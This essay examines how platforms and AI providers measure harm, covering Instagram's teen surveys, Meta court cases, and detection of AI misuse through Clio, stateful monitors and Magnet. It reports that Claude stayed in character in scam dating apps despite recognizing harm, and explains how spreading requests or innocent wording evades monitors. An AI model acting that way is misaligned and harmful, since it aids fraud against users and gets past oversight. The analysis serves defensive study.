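Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, explained that his email used initial data and that the research team later lowered the figure for unwanted advances to 13%. The Record traced the 13% to the Instagram survey. The results by sex suggest that the other two figures were also too high, since an average for all teenagers can't normally exceed the rates for both girls and boys. The researchers left out people whose sex Instagram hadn't recorded, about 27% of the whole sample, but the bullying rate in that group would have had to be around one in two for 21.8% of all 13-to-15-year-olds to have been bullied. News reports such as The Hill's *Former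 Meta staffer’s allegations renew calls for kids online safety bill* still repeated the initial figures, but the ones in the court filing are a better guide.

The researchers also gave the survey to a holdout group, users from whom Instagram had withheld its recent well-being features. Comparing the two groups shows what the features changed, which a survey of ordinary users alone can't do. People with the features were less likely to have seen disturbing violence and had less trouble posting, but they had more worries about how Instagram used their data. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. On the other issues Instagram tested, its half-year of work made no detectable difference in what users reported.

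### How 13% and 0.05% can both be true

Thirteen percent of young teenagers received unwanted sexual advances in a week, and only about 0.05% of views on Instagram were of bullying or harassment. These figures look contradictory, but they count different things:

| | Prevalence | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Views | People |
| What qualifies | Content that breaks the company's rules | Anything that the respondent thinks fits the question |
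| Who decides | A reviewer or an AI labeler | The person affected |
| Effect of repetition | Every view adds to the total | One "yes", however often it happened |

Suppose 1,000 teenagers each see 2,000 pieces of content in a week, and 130 of them each receive one message with an unwanted sexual advance. In a survey, 13% would report receiving one. Prevalence, the share of views that break a rule, would be at most 0.0065% (130 of 2,000,000 views), and only if the company samples private messages and all 130 break a rule. If only half break a rule, prevalence is about 0.003%, but the survey result is still 13%.

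Dividing by views makes sense for a public post that spreads widely, because its harm grows roughly with its audience. It makes much less sense for harassment, where one person reading one message may be the entire harm. If teenagers spend more time scrolling through harmless videos, harassment's share of views falls even though they receive just as many harassing messages. Similarly, the few hundred threats sent by the man who used one-cent payments would be a tiny share of a bank's millions of ordinary payment descriptions.

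Many people can see violating content even when its prevalence is low. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a teenager who sees 2,000 pieces of content a week will come across an average of one instance of bullying in that time. Pinterest's team suggests a complementary metric called user reach, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item, but leaves the details to future work.

### Bejar's criticism and Meta's reply

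Bejar's main objection is that Meta's rules don't cover most of the distress users experience. When he ran Facebook's safety group, until 2015, well over 90% of the problems that users reported didn't technically violate company policy. In half of the experiences that teenagers flagged as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) gave the example of sending vulgar sexual messages to children, which doesn't necessarily break Instagram's rules.

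He also argued that user reports understate the problem. Of the 51% who had a bad experience each week, he wrote, only 1% reported the content, and only 2% of those got it taken down. That is 100 reports and two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience. His 51% is probably the survey's 51.6%, which includes people who were tired of ads or whose app had crashed. If so, the comparison exaggerates how badly reporting works, because those people had no offending post to report. A fair comparison would start from the people who had been bullied or harassed.

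His earlier work at Facebook supports the point that the number of reports depends on how a company asks for them. His group rewrote its reporting tool in language it had tested with teenagers, and the tool asked what had happened and how they felt. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the process after starting it rose from 11% to 82%, even though the new process had more steps and covered more kinds of problem. A company that counted only completed reports might have thought that bullying had risen sharply.

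The same research suggests that harm is hard to detect from a sender's intentions. Among people who had posted content that others reported, about 90% said they meant it positively or neutrally, 6% said they knew it might upset someone, and 4% said they wanted to provoke. People have a reason to deny meaning harm, so the 90% is surely too high. But if the true share is even half that, many of the senders are ordinary users, and Bejar's proposal to begin with private, respectful feedback suits them better than a ban. The feedback also makes it easier to identify those who carry on after receiving it.

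Bejar argued that Meta's staff work toward whatever the company measures. "For Meta, a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist," he wrote. So he wanted regulators to make companies survey teenagers continuously and publish the results every quarter, much as they do their earnings. The surveys would ask, for example, whether the person had received unwanted sexual advances in the past seven days.

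Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that surveys of users' perceptions and counts of views are different kinds of data and don't conflict, The Hill reported. He added that such surveys had led the company to create features including warnings on hurtful comments.

Stone was right about the arithmetic, as the example of the 1,000 teenagers shows, but his reply doesn't justify Meta's earlier claim that prevalence is the best measure of the platform's safety. If the two metrics measure different things, prevalence shows how well Meta enforces its rules, and a parent who wants to know how likely a 14-year-old is to be harassed needs the survey. Meta regularly published prevalence figures, while the survey results became public through a whistleblower and a lawsuit.

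If a company's results depend on surveys, it could game those too, by choosing gentler wording or sending the questions when fewer teenagers are likely to answer. Bejar's proposal would need somebody outside the company to control the questions and the sampling.

### What the courts have added

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). According to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026), the jurors found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In September a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, on subjects including hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New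 Mexico Jury Finds*.

These verdicts concern Meta's honesty, and they don't establish that its prevalence figures were wrong or that surveys are more accurate. A company can mislead people with a correct number by presenting it as a measure of something else.

In August a judge in the first case also ordered new protections for children in New Mexico. An advocate quoted by Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, welcomed the court's power to evaluate whether the protections work. That evaluation will require measuring harm before and after the change, and prevalence would be a poor measure for messages from strangers. Meta said that it had been transparent about how hard it is to find bad actors and that it would appeal.

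A separate settlement that month between Meta and 52 attorneys general gives an independent auditor access to the company's raw data. But Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the audit reports will apparently be confidential, so the public probably won't see the figures.

### A survey that no platform runs

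Researchers can also question teenagers without a company's help. In *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 between February and December 2025. The participants came from a standing panel designed to represent the whole country, and the survey covered their experiences online and offline over the past four weeks.

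Across both settings, 29.6% had been harassed and 44.3% had seen somebody else harassed. Some harms were far more common online:

| In the past four weeks | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Saw unwanted sexual images | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Saw violent imagery | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Saw content encouraging self-harm | 9.6% | 5.1% |

Asking about offline life as well tests the common defense that social media merely reflects what happens everywhere. For unwanted sexual images, the gap between online and offline is too large for that defense to hold. But such a gap is less surprising for images than it would be for insults, because people rarely hand each other photographs.

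An outside survey can compare companies, which no company's own survey does. Among TikTok users, 42.8% blamed the app for disrupted sleep, compared with 28.3% of Instagram users, 11.3% of people who send text messages and 0.6% of people who use email. The teenagers were reporting what they believe keeps them awake, so their answers don't prove that they would sleep better without TikTok.

The survey's independence limits its sample size. With 482 people, the 13.5% figure for unwanted sexual images has a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 17%, and accounting for the survey's weighting would widen it. A harm that affects one teenager in 1,000 would probably not appear in the results. Instagram can ask far more people the same question at almost no cost.

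### What people can't or won't report

Surveys find harm that no rule covers, but they depend on people's memory. Someone may report an upsetting message from three weeks ago as if it came in the past seven days, which raises the measured rate, or forget a minor insult by the end of the month, which lowers it. Instagram's survey probably reduced the first error by including the answer "more than 7 days ago," which gave people a way to report older events.

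A survey's wording matters at least as much. Instagram's definition of bullying included being insulted, disrespected or left out, so two teenagers could easily disagree about whether the same joke qualified. Researchers sometimes leave definitions to respondents on purpose. In a survey for WeProtect Global Alliance's *Estimates of childhood exposure to online sexual harms and their risk factors*, respondents decided who counted as a "peer", so some may have included young adults.

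Results from different surveys are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues found that 29.1% of girls and 15.5% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts or messages. Instagram's figures for ages 13 to 15 were almost the same, at 27.4% and 14.6%, even though Lee and colleagues asked about four weeks and every kind of communication, while Instagram asked about seven days on one app. The longer period and broader scope should have made Lee and colleagues' figures much higher, so differences in wording, age, country or year must have hidden the gap.

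Surveys also miss people who don't answer. Only 67.5% of Instagram's respondents finished the survey, and since age was the last question, the results by age leave out everyone who quit early. Suppose 1,000 teenagers start a survey, 675 finish, and 13% of those report an unwanted advance. The true rate would be about 9% if nobody who quit had received one, and about 17% if those who quit were twice as likely to have received one as those who finished. A survey inside an app also can't reach people who have already left because of harassment. Ethical limits narrow the sample further, since questions about sexual abuse can distress children who have lived through it.

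Careless answers lower a survey's specificity. If 2% of people tap one of Instagram's three options at random, about 0.7% of all respondents will falsely say that something happened in the past week. These false reports hardly matter for a harm that affects 13% of teenagers, but they would far outnumber the true reports of one that affects 0.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would work here too, but nobody has a gold set of what really happened to the respondents.

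Finally, people can't report what they haven't noticed. Instagram asked users whether they had ever found out that an account was pretending to be them, which misses anyone who was impersonated but never found out. It asked whether they had seen anything false or misleading, which counts only the falsehoods they recognized. It also asked whether an account that "seemed fake" had contacted them, and a man who has spent a month chatting with a scammer he takes for a friend would answer no.

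## What AI usage records reveal about permitted harm

A company that runs an AI assistant has a record of each request and answer, but it seldom learns what the user did with the answer. If a scammer has ChatGPT translate a love letter into Indonesian and sends it over Telegram, OpenAI's records show a translation. The man who receives the letter may complain to his bank or the police, but he has no reason to complain to OpenAI. Misuse is easier for a company to notice when it costs the company money, as when a shop pays a false refund claim, or when the harm appears in the company's own records, as when Commonwealth Bank's customers put threats in payment descriptions.

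AI companies therefore have few reliably labeled examples of abuse. The bank's experts could label abuse by reading the messages, but a reviewer can't label the love letter correctly without knowing who will receive it and whether the sender means it.

### Innocuous requests and missing outcomes

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places "a meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone, where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. OpenAI gives no figure for this share. Its examples are everyday tasks: translating text, modifying code, and creating a website. A scam center in Myanmar used ChatGPT to write material for its frauds, draw up schedules, and assign desks and dormitory places. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that hackers' most common use of AI, for research and troubleshooting, "mirrors that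 of standard users."

Providers do sometimes find out what happened next:

- **The user comes back.** A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, OpenAI found, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a weapons team in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why it had failed.
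- **The output appears in public.** One prompt from a Russian-linked account produced seven tweets, and OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57.
- **The target asks the same assistant.** In every scam operation that OpenAI disrupted in the three months before its October 2025 report, it also saw people asking ChatGPT about the scam and getting a correct warning.
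- **The target happens to be an investigator.** One Cambodian group sent a scam text to a member of OpenAI's own staff, who could then watch the fake investors in its WhatsApp group talk to each other.

The third of these could be a useful source of ground truth, because one company's records may contain both the scammer's drafts and the victim's question. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tries to match them.

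Providers know more about the effects of propaganda than of fraud because public posts are much easier to follow than private messages, and investigators can't look up a victim's bank transfers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that most posts from two Chinese campaigns had drawn little or no response. But propaganda can't always be found. Google Threat Intelligence Group hadn't found the content that propagandists made with Google's tools anywhere online, which could mean that nobody posted it or that Google missed it.

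### The dating agency that didn't exist

A romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait" shows that much of a fraud can be ordinary office work. The scammers were very probably in Cambodia and targeted young Indonesian men. They used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, plus one account that connected OpenAI's models to their own software.

The scam began with social media advertisements for a high-end dating service called "Klub Romantis", aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT continued the conversation alongside automated replies and invited him to join a dating site. The site showed him supposedly available women and a stream of AI-written congratulations to clients who didn't exist.

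Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and urged him to complete a series of tasks, each of which cost more than the last. He might have to buy a VIP card or pay a hotel deposit. Finally the scammers invented a large fee and, when he had paid all he could, blocked him. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is about $1,200.)

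Many of the scammers' requests to ChatGPT could have come from a real dating agency. They asked for advertising copy, help with their website, analysis of their accounts, and translation between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. But they also had it write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end, and some users who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". A more careful group could have used ChatGPT only for the advertisements and translations, leaving neither clue.

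OpenAI says the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but later explains that it relied mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. It couldn't verify this. Staff who report to a supervisor have a reason to exaggerate, so these figures are weak evidence of what victims lost.

Anthropic found a larger operation in April 2026. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but Claude played the characters behind about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, the deception and the charges for messages "were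 not visible from inside any exchange", so even a perfect reviewer who saw one conversation at a time could have approved nearly all of them. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character.

### How the cases came to light

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The reports give enough detail to trace some cases to particular evidence:

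| Kind of evidence | Case | What investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | A Russian-linked ChatGPT account writing about African politics | A lead from Meta |
| Link to known attacks | ChatGPT accounts drafting deceptive emails in Chinese, English and Japanese | An address that had reportedly sent such emails and had also registered an account |
| Link to banned accounts | A reseller giving more than a dozen customers access to Claude | Logins through the same intermediary servers as a banned group |
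| Classifier | A grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | A request blocked by Anthropic's biological safety classifier |
| Coordinated output | A network of about 70 fake news sites | Nearly identical articles published within three minutes |
| The attack itself | Criminals planning to exploit an unknown software flaw | Code with textbook-style comments and an invented severity score, typical of AI |

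Some of these clues may have turned up only after an investigation began. For many other cases, the companies say only that they found the accounts through "internal investigations" or "internal detections", and they don't say what the first clue was in the Date Bait or dating app cases. Outsiders therefore can't tell which method finds the most abuse.

The methods in the table mostly depend on things an ordinary-seeming user wouldn't do, such as sharing servers with banned accounts or publishing the same article on many sites. Other users were identified by what they wrote. A Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers and request quotes, and Anthropic says each request seemed "individually mundane". But he also had Claude write briefings to his director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A buyer who kept the purpose to himself would have been much harder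 to identify.

Anthropic also warns that it chose its cases for being notable and novel, so they don't represent typical misuse. The newest reports may cover even less typical cases. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, Google's September 2026 report describes attackers shifting from simple prompts to AI agents. That shift matters for security but reveals little about a person who misuses a chatbot from his own account.

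Press reports complement usage records because journalists usually start with an effect and work back to the tool. *Generative AI Misuse*, a study by Nahema Marchal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, examined about 200 reported incidents from January 2023 to March 2024. Most involved easily available features that took little technical skill to use, such as imitating a person's face or voice. The study also describes uses that were neither openly malicious nor clearly against a tool's terms, such as politicians addressing voters in languages they didn't speak without saying that AI had produced the speech. The incidents show that permitted harm was already a recognizable part of the problem in 2024, before providers had published many cases of their own. Journalists prefer striking stories, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

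### Finding harms that nobody has listed

A classifier looks for harms that somebody has already described. To look for others, Anthropic built Clio, a system that groups conversations by subject without a list of subjects to start from. Alex Tamkin and colleagues described it in a 2024 paper. It works in five steps:

1. **Summarize.** An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted. It can also record other features, such as the language.
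2. **Remove personal details.** The model's instructions tell it to leave out names and anything else that could identify someone.
3. **Cluster.** Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then gathers nearby summaries into groups.
4. **Describe.** A model compares summaries inside and outside each group and writes a title and description. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a further check looks for private information that has slipped through.
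5. **Inspect.** Staff browse the groups, which Clio arranges under broader headings, and look for anything unexpected.

To test Clio, the team generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio identified the right topic for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can map common subjects, but weaker evidence that it can detect disguised abuse, because the artificial conversations were about what they appeared to be about.

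In real traffic, Clio exposed a set of accounts using similar prompts to mass-produce text meant to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke a rule, but the accounts' combined activity did. Clio also showed that Anthropic's existing classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own résumés and players working out the statistics of monsters in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

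Clio's privacy protections make rare harms harder to see. Suppose staff run it on a million conversations, and one in 100,000 is part of some new kind of abuse. If Clio discards groups smaller than 50, those ten conversations either disappear or end up in a larger, innocent group. Disguised requests end up in innocent groups even when they are common, because Clio groups conversations by meaning. For example, it would put a scammer's friendly remark about golf with other friendly remarks about golf.

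In 2025, Google researchers proposed Urania, which adapts Clio's approach by adding differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Clio has no such guarantee, as it relies on models following instructions and on the minimum group size. Anthropic has since used Clio to study the economy, emotional support and, in January 2026, a form of permitted harm.

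*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that strangers were following him, or write a message to a partner that the user sent unchanged. No usage policy forbids asking for either. The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300. They called this risk a potential for harm because they usually couldn't see what the user did next. In a few cases the user came back and expressed regret.

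### Counting Grok's image edits

One large case of feature abuse took place in public. In late December 2025, the social network X gave users an easy way to edit posted pictures with Grok, its built-in AI model. Without needing any special skill, people began replying to photographs of women with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results for anyone to see.

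Because the pictures were public, outsiders could estimate how many there were without X's help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days. It judged 65% of the sample to be sexualized, including 101 images that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all the images Grok posted, these results give about three million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the second figure.

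*The New York Times* separately estimated that 1.8 million of 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualized images of women over nine days in the same period. The gap between 41% and 65% is too large to be due to chance. The newspaper was deliberately cautious and counted only women, while the campaign group also counted men and children and used a broad definition that included swimwear. The group also didn't examine the original photographs, so its three million includes pictures that were already sexualized before Grok edited them and some that people made of themselves. Both estimates still show that this was a major use of the feature.

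On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers. Five days later it said it would stop all users from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. Reuters reporters later tried Grok's private chatbot on photographs of themselves and colleagues, and still got sexualized images in most attempts. The campaign group's method can't measure edits made in the private chatbot because it depends on Grok posting them publicly.

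### When two detectors disagree

A provider that scans its own records has to choose a detector, and two reasonable ones can find almost entirely different cases. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) showed this in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, a study of people who insult, threaten or try to coerce chatbots. This behavior is very different from fraud, but the method would work for other harms.

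The team ran two detectors on about 1.5 million user messages from 2023. One was a list of phrases, such as insults addressed to the assistant and commands to ignore its instructions. The other used the harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier. Together the detectors flagged 44,999 messages (3.0%), but they overlapped on only 3,240. The phrase list caught coercion that contained no offensive words, while the classifier mostly caught requests for offensive content about other people.

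The researchers then had an AI model check samples of the flagged messages, and a person rechecked some of its decisions. Multiplying each group by its measured precision gives an adjusted total:

| Flagged by | Messages | Precision | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Moderation classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
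| Total | 44,999 | 29.9% | 13,470 |

The adjusted rate is 0.90% of messages, less than a third of the raw rate. A company that published its detectors' raw output could easily be wrong by as much.

Adjusting for precision removes false alarms but does not account for missed cases. The team also checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four missed cases, or 13.8%. If those 29 were typical, the detectors missed about 200,000 cases, roughly 15 times as many as they found. The sample is far too small to support that number, and the 95% interval for the 13.8% runs from 5.5% to 30.6%. But even the lower end would mean about 80,000 missed cases, so the 0.90% is better read as the share that these two detectors can find. Zeng and colleagues caution that their data came largely from a site for testing and comparing chatbots, where people provoke them more than in everyday use.

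### What the published rates measure

AI companies have published few figures on harmful use that resemble the prevalence reports of Meta or YouTube. Those from 2025 and 2026 have very different denominators:

| Published figure | Denominator |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025: 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a given week |
| OpenAI, October 2025: 0.05% contain such signs | Messages |
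| Anthropic, January 2026: about 1 in 1,300 carries a severe risk of distorted beliefs | Conversations with Claude |
| OpenAI, October 2025: people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as for scams | Uses for scams, with no total given |
| Anthropic, 2026: 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse in a year | None |
| Anthropic, September 2026: about 35 research efforts linked to adversarial state institutions in 30 days | None |

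The first two figures describe the same problem, one as a count of people and the other as a count of messages. Like the figure on distorted beliefs, they concern harm to the user. None of the six figures gives the share of users who use AI to harm someone else, or the share of conversations in which they do so.

Anthropic's count of bans has the same weakness as a social network's count of removals. The 35 research efforts are more informative because they came from a systematic search, but most were ordinary civilian science.

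The scam ratio comes closest to a rate of feature abuse. OpenAI also says that people use ChatGPT to spot scams "millions of times a month". If that means at least two million, and people use it to spot scams at most three times as often as they use it for scams, then they use it for scams at least about 670,000 times a month. Both counts include only what OpenAI can recognize. Someone who asks whether a suspicious text is a scam states their purpose, which makes that use easier to recognize than a scammer's request to translate a love letter. The ratio probably overstates how protective ChatGPT is.

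## Recognising a harmful purpose spread over many AI requests

A provider can learn almost nothing about a person from a request to translate a love letter. Suppose the same person has also asked for a month of flirtatious messages, a website for a dating agency and a chart of what each client has paid so far. The requests could come from a romance scammer or from a small dating agency. Each is acceptable on its own, so a provider that checks them separately won't notice the possible scam.

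It can also be hard to tell from a single request to an AI agent whether the user's purpose is harmful. A user who has Claude click a button on a website may be testing the page or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives this example to explain why Anthropic began to look at a user's requests together.

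Stateful monitoring stores earlier activity and evaluates new activity together with it. Commonwealth Bank's detector did this for a month of payments between a sender and a recipient. An AI provider usually can't see who the recipient is, so its monitors mostly follow one user or one conversation.

### How much help an innocent-sounding fraudster gets

Providers would need such monitors less if models rarely gave useful help with fraud. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this on 14 models in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026). They wrote scripts for romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives, and police and policy experts checked them. Each script had 12 fixed prompts covering six stages of the crime, from planning to scaling up. One version stated the criminal purpose, and another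 asked for the same information in innocent terms.

An AI model then graded 20,088 responses from 1 to 6 on how directly a criminal could use them. It graded 88.5% as refusals or generic information and 5.6% as at least ready to use. Among responses from the two models whose safety training had been removed, 22.5% were at least ready to use.

Innocent wording raised the average grade by 0.86 points. The 88.5% figure combines both versions of the scripts, so it probably understates how much help a fraudster would get by hiding his purpose.

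The test is only mildly reassuring. Its newest models date from 2025, and it covers text but not images or voices. It also doesn't measure how much labor a model saves. The Date Bait scammers used ChatGPT largely for translation, advertising and accounts, and they may have gained more from the labor saved on office work than from any criminal know-how.

Models sometimes detect a harmful pattern across requests themselves. One refused a prompt because "this progression strongly indicates malicious intent", but in another run it answered the same prompt with technical details. A model normally has access to only the current conversation, so it can't detect a progression across several.

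### What a monitor keeps and when it scores

Anthropic's system keeps summaries. It works in four steps:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of words and images, into a short note on what the user wanted and what happened.
2. The model reads hundreds of these notes together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions.
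3. It assigns the pattern to a tier of harm. Its instructions describe the harms that Anthropic expects but also tell it to flag others.
4. Staff read the worrying reports, check the cited interactions and a random sample of the rest, and warn or ban the user if they confirm a violation.

The open-ended instruction in step 3 has been useful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list of expected harms didn't cover. (Clio also works from summaries, but it looks for patterns across many users.)

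Anthropic's reviewers rated 96% of the notes accurate enough for judging harm. If the other 4% were spread evenly, a user with 300 interactions would have about 12 misleading notes, which is a good reason for step 4. Sumers and colleagues say the reports were reliable but publish no precision or recall figures. Excluding known testers, the worst behavior they had found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

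A report on past use can justify a ban, but it may come too late to prevent the harm. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues designed a monitor that scores the user again at every new request (*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, 2025, revised April 2026). It gives each prompt a suspicion score and keeps the user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old they are. A second model reads those 30 together and decides whether to block the user.

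A longer record can be harder for a model to read, so keeping everything is not necessarily safer. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a model the complete log of a set of conversations. Its recall fell by about half when the harm was visible only across conversations, even though the log fitted easily within the amount of text the model could read at once. Recall fell much less with a memory of the 50 most telling fragments. The test had only 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, and Azarafrooz warns against using it to draw conclusions about real traffic.

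### Ranking harmful users above innocent ones

Brown and colleagues measured their monitor by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The researchers took biology questions that leading models answer and had a model rewrite them to be more dangerous. They kept only the rewritten questions that safety-trained models refused, then had a weaker model turn each into several milder ones. They simulated each user by drawing 10 to 400 prompts. Innocent users also asked about biology, so the monitor couldn't succeed by recognizing the topic.

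With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC was 0.71 for single prompts and 0.86 for users when the judge had a memory of 30 prompts. With a smaller model that the team had trained for the task, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Memory seems to help most when the judge is good at relating prompts to one another.

The precision figures are less convincing. When the monitor caught 90% of harmful users, its precision stayed between 13% and 19%, even as the harmful share of those users' prompts fell from one in ten to one in 4,000. Brown and colleagues present this as robustness, but it may just mean that the monitor flagged nearly everybody and that one test user in six was labelled "harmful", which would give a steady precision of about 17%. If histories were at most 400 prompts long, at least nine in ten "harmful" users at the one-in-4,000 share would have sent no harmful prompt, so no monitor could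 have recognized them.

### Scoring what a user has obtained

A monitor can score the topic of a user's requests, the purpose the user states or implies, or what the answers have enabled the user to do. Topic is a poor guide because a nurse and a poisoner may both ask about drug doses, and a stated purpose is easy to fake. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) therefore score what the user has obtained.

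In Magnet, experts first list the components a harmful project needs. For a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, the list might include a fake login page and an email template. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which components they contain. Magnet adds those components to the user's inventory and flags the user once the inventory holds a large enough share of any one list.

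The researchers compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 cases, some of them built from real ChatGPT conversations:

| Monitor | Harmful cases caught | Innocent cases flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 | 95.5% | 75.0% |

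(The counts, and Magnet's precision, follow from the published percentages if half of the cases were harmful.)

Giving the monitor memory of earlier sessions made a large difference. The type of memory mattered much less, since Magnet caught only five more cases than the ranked messages did, which could be chance. Adding innocent sessions to the harmful histories changed the results little. This is encouraging because most people who misuse an assistant presumably also use it for ordinary things.

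Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices, and Magnet can recognise only projects that an expert has already broken down. Magnet suits harms with distinctive components. A romance scam needs translations, friendly messages and a website, but a real dating agency would need the same components. A company's security team may also legitimately build a fake login page to train its staff. In such cases the monitor needs evidence of purpose, and Isak and Dressman accept that providers could use such evidence as a separate signal.

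Magnet's inventory also never shrinks. Suppose a list has four components, and an innocent web developer has a 20% chance of obtaining each one in any given year. The chance of holding all four rises from 0.16% after one year to about 20% after five, even though the developer's work has become no more suspicious. Letting old entries expire would fix this, but Magnet would then miss very slow projects.

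### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor can correctly flag a conversation as harmful but do so at the wrong point. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured the timing of 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some transcripts the user spreads a harmful aim over several requests, and in others somebody else hides an instruction to the agent in material it reads, such as an email.

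Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the window opens at message 25, when the agent agrees to send a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt a user who has done nothing visibly wrong, while one at message 71 would be too late to stop the data from being sent.

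The table shows results on the spread-out requests for four monitors, all using the same model, Gemma 4. Each could flag at most 10% of innocent conversations.

| What the monitor reads | What it scores | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The conversation so far | The purpose of all the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
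| The conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation | The agent's behavior | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor that scored the overall purpose had the best AUC but the worst timing. Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

An early flag is useful if it only leads to closer monitoring, but it is a mistake if the provider blocks the user for steps that an innocent person might also take. Some of the flags were only slightly early, and counting those up to four messages before the window as well timed raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, the researchers chose the thresholds using the same transcripts they scored. Choosing them on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's timing scores by about 12 points on average.

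The monitors also flagged transcripts in which the agent did no harm. The researchers copied the harmful transcripts and edited the copies so that the agent refuses at the point where it originally began to do harm. With most models, the monitors that scored actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A user who makes a bad request and gets a refusal may deserve some attention, but the refusal has already prevented the harm.

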